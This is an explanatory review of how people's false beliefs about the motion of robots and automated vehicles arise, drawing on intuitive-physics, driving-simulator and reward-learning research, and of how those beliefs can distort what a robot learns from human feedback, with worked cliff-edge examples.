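# False beliefs about how robots and automated vehicles move: what human-subject studies show, and the harm that can follow

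## What a false belief about dynamics is, and why it stays hidden

People who work with robots or share the road with automated vehicles constantly predict how the machine will move, including how soon it will stop, whether it will slip, and what it will do when something blocks its way. Some of these predictions are wrong, and the person making them may not know it. Suppose a designer shows someone two routes for a delivery robot, a short one along the top of a steep bank and a long way round. The person thinks the ground is slippery, expects the robot to slide off the bank, and picks the long route. In fact the ground is firm and the short route is safe. The designer sees only the choice and concludes that this person likes long routes. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar case to motivate a randomised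 experiment on whether such beliefs alter what people teach a machine.

The person in this story wants the robot to arrive quickly and in one piece, as the designer does, and is wrong only in their prediction.

### The terms

The *dynamics* of a system are the rules by which its situation changes after an action. Researchers write them as a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that situation s′ comes next if the system takes action a in situation s. For the robot on the bank, s is "at the edge", a is "roll forward", and T gives the chance that the robot ends up a metre further on and the chance that it ends up at the bottom. T stands for the *true dynamics*, the rules that actually hold. A person's idea of those rules is their *internal model*, T^H, which driving research usually calls a mental model. A *false belief about dynamics* is a difference between T^H and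 T.

A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each outcome according to how good or bad it is. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation. *Feedback* is anything a person tells or shows a learning system, such as a choice between two routes, a rating, a correction to a planned path, a press of the stop button, or a demonstration. In *reward learning*, a program infers the person's reward function from their feedback, and the robot then follows a policy that scores well on it.

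An example with invented numbers shows how much the internal model matters. Suppose a person loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, and the short route saves six steps but includes one step at the edge. Someone who puts the chance of slipping there at one in three expects to lose about 33 points to save six, so they choose the detour. Someone with the same reward function who puts the chance at zero takes the short route. Even a small false belief can change the choice, because a person will choose the detour whenever they put the chance of slipping above 6 per cent.

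Most reward-learning methods make what Shaheen and colleagues call the matched-dynamics assumption, that the person's internal model equals the true dynamics. Under that assumption, the detour loses six points for no benefit, so the program must attribute it to either a preference for long routes or random error. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) argue instead, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, that an action that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one available under the person's internal model. In one of their examples, a simplified internal model can lead to a car skidding on an icy road.

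### Physics and controlled behaviour

A vehicle's dynamics consist of its physics, such as friction, inertia and braking distance from a given speed, and its controlled behaviour, such as what the software makes it do when an obstacle appears. A person can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a driver may know how far a car travels under hard braking but be mistaken about whether it will start to brake by itself.

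A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates the second layer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car occasionally asks for confirmation before proceeding, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo says its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but some froze and caused traffic jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Fortune (2025) that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when unsure and ask for remote help. A motorist waiting behind one of the frozen cars could have understood its brakes, tyres and weight perfectly and still wrongly expected it to take its turn.

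Waymo then announced a fleetwide software update to make its cars cross such junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). People have a lifetime of practice with physics, which doesn't change, but controlled behaviour differs between makers and between driving modes. An update can also make a correct belief false without changing how the car looks.

### Preferences, trust and beliefs about skill

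A false belief is easy to mistake for a preference because both can produce the same choice. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) describes a fully waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. When it rains, a user who thinks water will damage the robot wants it to stay on covered walkways. A learning program may then assign a higher reward to covered walkways, and the robot will take detours to use them even in sunshine. One way to tell whether the user has a false belief or a preference is to tell them that the robot is waterproof. If they then send it through the rain, their earlier choice was based on the false belief, but they may still want it under cover for another reason, perhaps because a wet robot drips on the floor, which would be a preference. This test fails if the user doesn't accept the correction.

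Trust is an attitude towards a machine, often as a whole, whereas a belief about dynamics is a prediction about a particular kind of event. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust as a single overall self-report. A driver can report that she trusts her car without revealing whether she expects it to brake for a parked lorry. The simulator study *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) measured trust and belief separately. Its 26 drivers met a stationary vehicle in their lane, once while driving manually and once with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a chosen gap to the car ahead. Among the drivers who already used such a system, the safety margins they kept correlated strongly with their mental model of what it would do in that situation. The study found no influence of trust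 on behaviour. With so few drivers, neither result is secure, especially the lack of an effect, but the study does show that a measure of trust cannot stand in for a measure of belief.

Trust in one of a vehicle's capabilities can also affect trust in another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) considers a car that both drives and converses with its driver. After a failed manoeuvre, a few good conversations could restore the driver's acceptance before the driving has improved. The paper treats it as an open question whether experience with one capability misleads people about another.

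Beliefs about skill are harder to separate from beliefs about dynamics. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, discusses a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow one well away from it. Someone who prefers the cliff road may be assuming that the trained car will steer almost perfectly. That is a belief about the car's policy, or which actions it will choose, whereas the belief about slippery ground is about what happens after an action, however well the robot chose it.

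Beliefs about a system's skill and beliefs about its dynamics can overlap. Dandekar and colleagues count actuators that carry out commands imprecisely among the limits on a system's skill, but that imprecision could equally count as part of its dynamics. And pedestrians and passengers have no say in what the car's software selects, so to them its choices are simply part of how the car behaves. The two beliefs still make different kinds of claim. "It is a good driver" rates the car, while "it will stop for me at this kerb" predicts an event, and a person can be right about the rating but wrong about the event.

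### Why the belief stays hidden

Designers usually ask people which behaviour they prefer, and seldom what they expect to happen. *RENEW* (2026), which presents a way to train simulated worlds on human judgements, shows that the two questions can get different answers. A simulated robot might reach its goal sooner by passing straight through a wall. A person may choose that path when asked which is better, but would reject it when asked which is realistic. The question about realism would also have exposed the belief in the opening case, because the person would have called a video of the robot rolling safely along the bank unrealistic.

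Records of what people do have a similar gap. As Reddy and colleagues point out, these records contain situations and the actions people took in them. They don't include the outcome each person expected, and a designer can't look it up because it may never have occurred. Collecting more feedback doesn't fill the gap. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a belief that many people share biases all their answers in the same direction.

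The person who holds the false belief is no better placed to notice it. Someone who thinks the ground is slippery takes this as a fact about the ground, not as an opinion that might be worth mentioning. Asking people how well they understand a machine doesn't reveal false beliefs either. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment on displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians, 78 per cent of participants on average reported a high understanding of such vehicles. That figure measures only how well informed the participants felt, since someone with a confident false belief would have given the same answer as an expert.

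A false belief can also stay hidden because a person who avoids a supposed danger never sees it disproved. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". In one such trap, people judge by a single feature and ignore the rest. According to Liu et al. (2025), this trap persists even when learners have many chances to try the options that would prove them wrong. People caught in it also often fail to notice when the rewards later change, which suggests that users may not notice a software update. Shaheen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to robots. A cautious user can keep stopping the robot before it attempts the action that would reveal its true dynamics.

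Avoidance only partly explains why false beliefs last. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* argues that avoidance slows the disproof of a belief but cannot strengthen it, so the error must have come from somewhere else. Avoidance also protects only the false belief that something safe is dangerous. People who wrongly believe that something dangerous is safe don't avoid it, but their belief can still last a long time if the situations that would disprove it are rare. A driver who wrongly expects cruise control to brake for stationary vehicles may go for months without meeting one, and every uneventful trip will feel like confirmation.

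Seeing how a robot really moves once may not be enough to correct a false belief. Shaheen and colleagues cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence. They also say that people may attribute a surprising outcome to some other cause, so a person who watches the robot cross the bank safely could decide that it was lucky.

### Three roles, three kinds of harm

A *teacher or evaluator* gives feedback from which a system learns. If they hold a false belief about how the system moves, they can teach it a wrong reward function by rating good behavior too low or bad behavior too high. Gong imagines a robot vacuum that cannot grip hardwood and so should stay out of a living room with a hardwood floor. A user who doesn't know this marks it down for skipping the room. If the user also thinks that the vacuum cleans only one room at a time, they may rate it highly when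 it gets stuck in there and slowly cleans the floor. These errors waste time. A teacher who mistook an icy bank for firm ground would do more harm, because they would approve the route from which the robot falls. The system also keeps acting on what it learned after the teaching ends, in places and weather that the teacher never considered.

An *operator or supervisor* acts while the machine is running, so a false belief leads directly to a wrong intervention or to none. Gong's example is a factory worker who underestimates a robot's ability to handle delicate parts. She fetches the parts herself, which is less efficient, or stops the robot midway. If the robot continues anyway, she trusts it less. On the road, failing to intervene is the more worrying error. With driver assistance, the car steers, brakes or accelerates while the driver remains responsible for supervising it, and a driver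 who expects the car to brake has no reason to brake. In the cruise-control study, the risk of hitting the stationary vehicle was higher with the system on than in manual driving, for both experienced and new users.

A *bystander* (a pedestrian, a cyclist, the driver of the car behind) can be injured by a system they did not choose and whose manual they have not read. In the interviews for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a user of a semi-autonomous car complained that in its "Chill" mode it stopped completely at a speed bump instead of slowing down. The paper points out that stops like this, though technically safe, could lead to a collision with a following driver who does not expect them. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes an account in which the same driver may follow an automated vehicle closely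 after watching it drive smoothly, and stay far back after one abrupt stop. Either distance may be wrong for what the vehicle does next.

Bystanders also react in different ways. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant who found an automated car's speed changes unpredictable tended to overtake it, while others kept a larger distance or waited for it to move first. Every driver who noticed a difference in how the cars behaved also responded to it. These findings come from the drivers' own comments, which show that impressions alter driving but not whether the impressions were correct.

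The same person can have more than one role. A driver who brakes because she wrongly thinks the car has not detected a cyclist is supervising the car, and if the manufacturer uses her braking as training data, she is also teaching it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study traces a false belief from its origin to a harm. Psychology experiments can show that people misjudge motion in consistent ways, but someone who misjudges the flight of a ball may not misjudge a robot. Mathematical analysis can show what a learning program will infer if a person's belief is false, but not whether anyone holds that belief. In randomised experiments, researchers can test whether a belief affects people's feedback by changing the belief and keeping the goal the same. However, the beliefs they plant may be cruder than the ones people already hold.

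Inferring beliefs from behaviour lets researchers study beliefs people already have, but several internal models tend to explain the same actions equally well, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. To rule some out, they observe people on several tasks whose goals are known, or assume that the internal model is fairly close to the true dynamics. Tests with drivers and pedestrians record what people do when a vehicle surprises them, often in a simulator, where a mistake injures no one. Surveys can estimate how common a belief is if their questions test for it. Accident investigations deal with real injuries, but investigators have to work out afterwards what the person expected, sometimes without being able to ask. In trials of remedies, if accurate information alone changes what people do, their earlier behaviour probably rested on a false belief.

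## Psychology experiments on how people misjudge motion and vehicles

Psychologists were testing people's beliefs about motion decades before anyone asked the public to judge a robot. This research, known as *intuitive physics*, studies how people use everyday understanding to predict the motion of objects. Researchers usually present a simple situation, ask what happens next, and compare the answer with mechanics. People have no stake in where a ball rolls, so their preferences hardly affect their answers, and a wrong answer points to a wrong prediction. Feedback about a robot is rarely such clear evidence of a wrong prediction.

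### Curved tubes and thrown balls

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. In the best-known problem, a ball rolls out of a curved tube. Nothing pushes it sideways after it exits, so inertia keeps it moving in a straight line in the direction it was heading at the exit. Many students drew a path that kept curving. McCloskey and colleagues found that over half the students showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses.

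In a related 1981 study, Caramazza and colleagues asked participants how a weight swinging on a string would fall if the string were cut just as the weight reached the end of its swing. The weight is at rest for that instant, so it drops straight down. About a third of participants expected it to fall along a curve, as if it were still moving.

According to *Intuitive Physics* (Scientific American, 1983), people in these tests tend to follow what historians call impetus theory, which dates from the three centuries before Newton. In this theory, a push gives an object an impetus that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. A ball from a curved tube would carry a curved impetus.

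That explanation fits throwing less well. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) ran five experiments, and in their paper-and-pencil tests up to half of the participants believed that a ball goes on accelerating after it leaves the hand. In fact its forward speed can only fall, because nothing is pushing it forward any more. Observers shown animations made the same mistake when the ball left the hand at a shallow angle, and they also accepted a wide range of wrongly shaped paths. Under impetus theory, the ball should slow from the moment of release as its impetus drains away, so these people were not following that theory either. Hecht and Bertamini conclude that their findings conflict with attempts to liken everyday understanding to pre-Newtonian physics. If they are right, people have a loose set of expectations that vary from case to case, and a designer can't correct for them all with one adjustment.

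People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, used the curved tube again but asked people to pick out the natural path instead of drawing it. They showed the event either as a static picture or in motion, and adults did better with motion. So someone who draws the wrong path may still recognise the right one when they see it in motion, although the animated throws show that motion doesn't prevent every error.

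### Roughly correct physics, noisy perception

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) and Smith and Vul (2013) offer a more charitable explanation, that many errors come from applying roughly correct physics to noisy perceptions. A person watching a ball slightly misjudges its position and speed, then predicts what happens next using rules close to the real ones. In the notation of transition functions, T^H is close to T and the mistake is in s, the person's estimate of the present situation.

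Noise of this kind can bias people's predictions even when their errors in judging speed cancel out. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. Suppose a pedestrian understands this but misreads a car doing 50 km/h as doing 40 half the time and 60 the other half. The misread speeds average 50, but the predicted stopping distances are 64 per cent and 144 per cent of the true one, which average 104 per cent. A group's answers can therefore be too high or too low on average without anyone in the group holding a false belief about dynamics.

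The noisy-perception account fits errors in close calls, such as whether a rolling ball will just clear an edge, and errors that shrink when people get a better view. It explains the curved-tube errors poorly. Noise in judging which way the tube points at its end would scatter the drawn paths on both sides of the straight line, but the typical error continues the tube's bend. The account also doesn't easily explain the prediction that a thrown ball gains speed in mid-air. Someone who misreads the speed of a throw should predict a ball that is too fast or too slow throughout, not one that accelerates.

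*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. People walk over precarious ground and stack dishes in elaborate heaps, yet have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. The paper proposes that people draw on different intuitions depending on whether they have to act, watch or explain, rather than knowing some physical principles well and others badly.

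The way someone asks for feedback about a robot can therefore change which beliefs people use when they answer. A person who catches a sliding tray correctly might still give a low rating to a video of the same slide, or draw its path wrongly. The remedy also depends on why people misjudge the motion. A clearer view or a speed readout should help someone whose perception is noisy, but will do little for someone who applies the wrong rule to an accurate reading.

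### Changing lanes without seeing the road

Driving is a good test of whether practice removes such errors, since many adults have driven for thousands of hours. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, describes experiments that Wallis, Chatziastros and Bülthoff published in 2002. Drivers in a simulator tried to change lanes without seeing the road. They turned the wheel towards the new lane but left out the second half of the manoeuvre, so the car carried on across the new lane and off the road.

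The second half of a lane change is easy to overlook. At a steady speed, the angle of the steering wheel determines how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. To move into the left lane, a driver first turns the wheel to the left, which points the car at that lane. Returning the wheel to the centre only stops the heading from changing further, so the car still points left. The driver has to turn the wheel to the right of centre until the car points down the road again, then centre it.

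If a driver at 72 km/h forgets this while the car is pointing five degrees to the left, the car drifts sideways at about 1.7 metres per second and crosses a 3.5-metre-wide lane every two seconds.

Cloete and Wallis (2009), whose work Xu also describes, tested a longer manoeuvre, in which drivers swerve around an obstacle and return to their own lane. This takes three steering movements, but drivers who could not see the road made two.

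| Manoeuvre | Steering movements it needs | Movements drivers made without seeing the road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a corner | 1 | 1 |
| Changing lane | 2 | 1 |
| Swerving round an obstacle and back | 3 | 2 |

Drivers cornered well without vision, so being unable to see does not by itself explain the problem. Cloete and Wallis infer that drivers act as if the car's sideways speed were proportional to the angle of the steering wheel, when the wheel actually controls sideways acceleration. Under this internal model, a car always faces straight ahead, glides sideways while the wheel is turned, and stops gliding when the wheel returns to the centre. Changing lanes would then take one movement of the wheel, and going round an obstacle and back would take two, which are exactly the movements drivers made.

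People with this belief can still drive because, with the road in view, they see the car pointing the wrong way and correct course without realizing it. As a result, neither they nor anyone else notices the error. Xu suggests that drivers focus on where the car is in the lane and are unaware of what their hands do to get it there.

Other researchers had found no such failure. In the 1980s, Godthelp hid the road for one to three seconds, and drivers changed lanes about as well as they did with full vision. Hildreth and colleagues got a similar result in 2000 with a two-second blackout. Zhao and Warren therefore attributed the failure to the longer blackouts that Wallis and colleagues used. Xu replies that a typical lane change takes more than two seconds, so a shorter blackout ends before drivers need to make the return movement. The earlier experimenters also restored the view immediately,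 which let drivers see how they had done and learn from it. Wallis and colleagues found that drivers do learn to change lanes in the dark after several trials if they see the result of each one.

Xu then tested for the error in other conditions. The experiments in the thesis had about 150 participants in total. A steering wheel tends to centre itself on a straight road, which might hide the return movement from drivers, so Xu built a circular road on which they had to hold the wheel at an angle throughout. They still made the error. *When flow is not enough* (Xu and Wallis, 2018) reports that drivers also made it when they could see *optic flow*, the streaming of the visual scene as one moves through it.

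Xu's test in a real car limits this finding the most. Drivers in an instrumented vehicle changed lanes accurately without being able to see, but back in the simulator they made the earlier error, even on a moving platform. Xu concludes that drivers normally use the forces they feel in a real car to steer, and warns against reading too much into simulator studies in which those forces are weak or absent.

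Drivers' false internal model of steering therefore leads to errors when they must rely on prediction alone, but in a real car the forces they feel supply what the model lacks. Many people who judge robots are more like drivers in a simulator, because someone who operates a vehicle remotely or rates a video of one doesn't feel those forces. Most demonstrations of the steering error come from Wallis's laboratory or from Xu, whom Wallis supervised.

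### Braking distance and closing speed

Under hard braking, a car's stopping distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance, and halving the friction doubles it. For *VehDyn*, a benchmark for programs that generate driving videos, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated the same manoeuvres with five types of vehicle, four levels of friction and four speeds. In emergency stops, braking distance rose more than proportionally with speed, especially on slippery roads. The type of vehicle made little difference.

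A person who assumes that braking distance grows in proportion to speed will badly underestimate it at higher speeds. If they know that a car stops in 12 metres from 50 km/h, they will allow 24 metres at 100 km/h, when the car needs about 49.

Errors about friction matter most when there is little time. The time left before a collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap shrinks. The closing speed is zero behind a lorry travelling as fast as the car, but it is the car's full speed if the lorry is parked. At 100 km/h, a car reaches a parked lorry 100 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds. On a dry road, with μ at 0.8, the car needs 49 metres to stop, so braking must start within about 1.8 seconds. On a slippery road, with μ at 0.4, it needs 98 metres, so braking must start within a tenth of a second. A supervisor who wrongly assumes the road is dry would think they could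 wait to see whether the car brakes by itself.

These calculations show how serious a given error would be, but they do not measure how many people make it. Wang and colleagues measured simulated vehicles and did not ask anyone to estimate a stopping distance. Noisy perception is also a serious alternative to false beliefs as an explanation for such errors. A person may know that speed and ice increase stopping distance, but misjudge the speed of an approaching car or fail to see the ice.

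Software also affects braking. Anti-lock brakes prevent skidding under heavy braking, but Xu notes that they have not always improved safety as much as one might expect, and tentatively suggests that they may not work the way drivers and other road users expect.

### What experience and appearance teach people to expect

People can build an accurate internal model of an unfamiliar machine through experience. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, participants steered using only the forces they felt, while the researchers changed the steering dynamics from one trial to the next. The researchers concluded that people can still build an internal model of the dynamics. Stavropoulos and colleagues had concluded the opposite from an experiment in which participants used a joystick to reach a target. The newer paper offers two explanations. The earlier motion platform moved at a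 nearly constant speed, and the organs of balance mainly register acceleration. Participants in the newer experiments also learned how they had done at the end of each trial.

Showing people the result at the end of each trial also helped with the blind lane change. Practice seems to correct an internal model when people make a prediction and then see the outcome. Ordinary driving seldom gives them such clear feedback, because drivers correct small errors before they have any visible result. The user of a household robot may get even less feedback, because they never see how a rejected route would have turned out.

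People who lack experience of a machine have to judge it by what it resembles. One hypothesis about the curved tube is that people overgeneralise from living things, since a person who walks out of a spiral maze does keep curving for a while. Hecht and Bertamini's experiments hint at something similar. Observers tended to tolerate impossible motion less as the ball got farther from the thrower, perhaps because people extend the thrower's influence to a ball that has already left the hand. If so, people might expect a robot with legs or a face to recover its balance or swerve as an animal would, but might not expect this of a box on wheels. Neither finding tests this extrapolation from balls to robots.

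The way a vehicle moves can also mislead onlookers. A car's nose dips when it brakes, and an onlooker might take a deep dip as a sign of hard braking and a short stop. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the size of the dip varied more with the type of vehicle than with its speed, possibly because of differences in suspension and mass distribution. Braking distance, however, depended much more on speed than on the type of vehicle. Someone who has learned to judge braking from the dip of one car could therefore misjudge how another car will stop.

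### Judging a vehicle from a drawn path or a short drive

Developers of automated vehicles regularly ask people to judge motion in a form nobody sees on the road. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed annotators two future paths drawn over camera images, one from an expert driver and one from planning software, and asked whether the software's path added a danger that the expert's path avoided. The annotators could replay the second before the decision, but they saw each future path only as a line on the image. Each judgement took about five seconds.

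Five people labelled 151 difficult scenes. The three who were researchers on the project agreed on 79 per cent of their labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The two who were not researchers were less consistent. Sun and colleagues found that these two had difficulty reconstructing the car's motion from the drawn path, which made it harder to anticipate what would happen and spot the danger.

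Two people are far too few to support a claim about the public, and Sun and colleagues warn against making one. Only one of the three researchers knew the full labelling scheme at the start. The other two at first produced noisy labels much like the outsiders' and improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions. The outsiders never received the same training. Some disagreements had nothing to do with motion. Annotators mistook a two-way road for a one-way road, or missed a small deviation because they hadn't used the magnifier. The study does suggest that imagining a car's motion from a line is a skill, and that people without it may confidently label a motion they have imagined wrongly. It doesn't establish whether they misunderstand how cars move or misread the picture.

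People can misjudge a vehicle's motion even when they are driving it. In *Evaluation of "As-Intended" Vehicle Dynamics using the Active Inference Framework* (Kidera, Miyaguchi and Yanagisawa, 2025), participants steered simulated cars along the centre of a winding course at a fixed 100 km/h, then rated from 0 to 10 how far the car had behaved as they intended. One professional test driver drove all 12 cars, which handled differently, and 60 ordinary licence holders each drove one car five times in a row.

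The researchers compared the ratings with variational free energy, which measures the error that remains after a computer model of a driver has learned from driving data how each car responds. A higher value means the car's behaviour is harder to predict. The professional tended to give lower ratings to cars that were harder to predict (correlation −0.80), but the ratings of the 60 ordinary drivers had almost no correlation with free energy (−0.02).

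However, when Kidera and colleagues computed the measure from each ordinary driver's own runs, it correlated at 0.78 with how far the driver strayed from the centre line and at 0.65 with the amount of corrective steering, but at only −0.28 with the drivers' ratings. Ratings of the same car varied widely, and one person's rating could change from run to run.

These results call for caution, partly because a single expert can't represent all experts. The ordinary drivers had no second car to compare with the first, so some may have rated generously and others harshly, which alone would weaken any correlation. The measure also uses the car's distance from the centre line as one of its inputs, which may partly explain why it is closely related to how far drivers strayed. Finally, it estimates what a driver could have learned about the car, not what anyone believed. Even so, a manufacturer who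 trained a car on these ratings would learn little about its handling, but would learn something useful from the record of corrective steering in the same 39-second runs. As with the lane change, what people can report about a vehicle differs from what they do with it.

### The case for relying on people's sense of physics

*RENEW*, the method for training simulated worlds on human judgements, is based on a much more optimistic view of those judgements. It uses people's reports of physics errors to repair a simulator. *RENEW* argues that even young infants expect objects to be solid and to persist when out of sight, and that spotting a violation takes much less expertise than demonstrating correct behaviour. The method is aimed only at coarse errors, such as an object that vanishes between frames, and not at violations of subtler laws.

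That restriction removes much of the apparent conflict with intuitive physics. The students who predicted a curved path for the ball would presumably still have objected if it had passed through the side of the tube. The *RENEW* paper cites a collection of 67,000 human annotations of generated videos, in which people judged physical violations reliably. Wang and colleagues likewise report that their overall score for the realism of vehicle motion agrees closely with human judgement. But that score adds together the vehicle's path, its speeds and angles, and its response to friction, so people could agree with the total and still overlook a wrong stopping distance. Wang and colleagues also describe emergency stops that look smooth but are physically invalid.

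The mathematics of the method shows what would happen if people did overlook such things. The annotator sees two short clips and picks the more realistic one. For each clip σ, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that its simulator gives to each step, which yields a score ℓ(σ). It then assumes that the person picks clip 0 over clip 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(σ⁰) − ℓ(σ¹)))).

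Training adjusts the simulator until these probabilities match people's choices, so the simulator moves towards whatever the annotators find plausible, which is T^H. T^H matches T on the solidity of walls, so the repair works there. But if half the annotators think that a thrown ball speeds up in mid-air, their choices will pull the simulator towards a world in which it does.

The experiments could not reveal this problem, because no people took part. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the answers, in mazes, sliding-tile puzzles and other small simulated tasks. With 1,600 of these answers, the simulator's accuracy in predicting moves in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. Training a simulator from nothing took around a million answers to match training on 1,000 recorded moves. Real annotators would add noise and, on matters like friction and stopping distance,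 possibly a shared bias. On those matters, a developer would do better to measure the vehicle than to ask people whether its motion looks right.

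## Theory: how a false belief about dynamics becomes a false record of what people want

A developer can get a good estimate of a robot's true dynamics, T, by measuring its braking and grip. But the developer still needs people to say which outcomes are good, and those people predict the robot's motion with their own internal model, T^H. The resulting program may plan with accurate dynamics but use a reward function learned from people who assumed different dynamics. Theorists have worked out what such a program will infer, mostly for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes how someone acts and infers the reward function behind the actions.

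### The choice formula

People don't always pick the option they expect to be best, so most methods assume *noisily rational choice*, meaning that they usually do. Suppose a person expects option a to be worth Q(a) points. According to the standard formula, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the most popular of its kind, the person picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)),

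where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. If β is 1, a person picks an option that is one point better 73 per cent of the time, and one that is four points better 98 per cent of the time.

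Beliefs about dynamics enter through Q. To value an action, a person has to weigh each situation that could follow by how likely they think it is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T^H(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)].

Here the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and V(s′) is the reward the person expects to collect from s′ onwards, which also depends on T^H. The learning program is given the person's choices but not their Q. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, it uses T in place of T^H and searches for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. Because T is fixed, the program can only account for the gap between T^H and T by changing the reward function.

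Noise can't explain the gap either. Lowering β moves the predicted choices towards an even split but never past it, so no value of β explains why someone would pick the apparently worse option 94 times out of 100.

### A robot at a cliff edge

An example with invented numbers shows how this works in both directions. A robot can reach its goal by a shortcut of 4 steps, 2 of them on tiles at the edge of a cliff, or by a detour of 8 steps. The person's true reward function gives +10 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Later rewards are not discounted, and the sums leave out the penalties for steps before a fall. On firm ground, the shortcut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour 10 − 8 = 2.

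In Case A the ground is firm, but the person believes that the robot has a one-in-three chance of slipping off at each edge tile. They expect it to get past both tiles with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so they value the shortcut at 4/9 × 6 − 5/9 × 100, or about −52.9, and choose the detour. The learner uses T, under which the robot never falls, so no penalty for falling can explain the choice. The learner can explain it only by adding a reward w for being on each edge tile. For the detour to be the better choice, 6 + 2w must be less than 2, so the learner infers that the person dislikes edge tiles by more than 2 points each.

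That is the smallest dislike that would explain the choice. If β is 0.05, the person takes the detour about 94 per cent of the time, and a learner that knows β and fits this rate will estimate the dislike at about 29 points per tile.

In Case B the ground is slippery, with a one-in-three chance of a fall on each edge tile, but the person thinks it is firm, so they compare 6 points with 2 and take the shortcut. The learner's model correctly includes a five-in-nine chance of a fall on the shortcut. If a fall takes away F points, the choice makes sense only if 4/9 × 6 − 5/9 × F is more than 2, so the learner infers that a fall takes away less than 1.2 points instead of 100. A learner that also fits how often the person takes the shortcut will infer that a fall is worth +6 points, as much as a safe arrival, because the person acts as if the shortcut is always worth 6 points.

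The error appears in whichever part of the reward function the designer leaves for the learner to estimate. If the designer had fixed the penalty for a fall at 100 in Case B and left the reward for edge tiles to be estimated, the learner would have inferred that the person strongly likes cliff edges, with a reward of more than 61 points per edge tile on each safe crossing.

The robot moves to a new map, where the direct route takes 5 steps, 3 of them on edge tiles, and the way round takes 10. In Case A the direct route is really worth 5 points and the way round 0. But with each edge tile marked down by more than 2 points, the direct route appears to be worth less than −1, so the robot goes round. If there is no way round and staying put scores 0, it never sets out. In Case B the robot has learned that a fall loses at most 1.2 points, so the direct route looks worth at least 0.6 and the robot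 takes it. It gets past all three edge tiles only 8 times in 27, so it falls about 70 per cent of the time.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Firm | Slippery |
| What the person believes | Slippery | Firm |
| Person's values for shortcut and detour | −52.9 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| What the learner infers | An edge tile costs more than 2 points | A fall costs less than 1.2 points |
| Robot's route on the new map | The way round | The cliff edge |
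| True expected score there | 0 (best possible: 5) | −68.9 (best possible: 0) |

Case B is the dangerous one, because an over-cautious robot can lose no more than the value of the delivery or the length of the detour, whereas the harm from a fall has no such limit. Better sensors won't help, because the robot already predicts its falls correctly but has learned to give them little weight. It applies that low weight wherever it might fall, including on staircases that the person judged correctly.

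A learner that used the person's false model of the dynamics in Case B would infer the right reward function, but its robot would then plan as if the ground were firm and fall anyway. To choose the detour, the robot needs the true dynamics for planning and the person's internal model for interpreting their choices. A designer can also set the penalty for a fall by hand, and most would for a hazard as obvious as a cliff, but this only works for harms the designer has thought of.

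### When the belief enters a judgement

Some feedback doesn't depend on T^H. Suppose the person in Case A watches both runs to the end and adds up only the rewards for events they saw. They get 6 for the shortcut and 2 for the detour, so they prefer the shortcut even though they believe the ground is slippery.

Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two accounts of how people compare clips of behaviour. In the *partial-return* model, a person adds up the rewards within each clip. In the *regret* model, they judge how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available ones. The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of

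V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V* is the value of acting as well as possible from situation s, and Q* is the value of taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. Both quantities involve looking ahead, so a person can only work them out with T^H. Someone who judges this way in Case A will call the shortcut a mistake of about 55 points even after seeing the robot arrive, because they think it was lucky.

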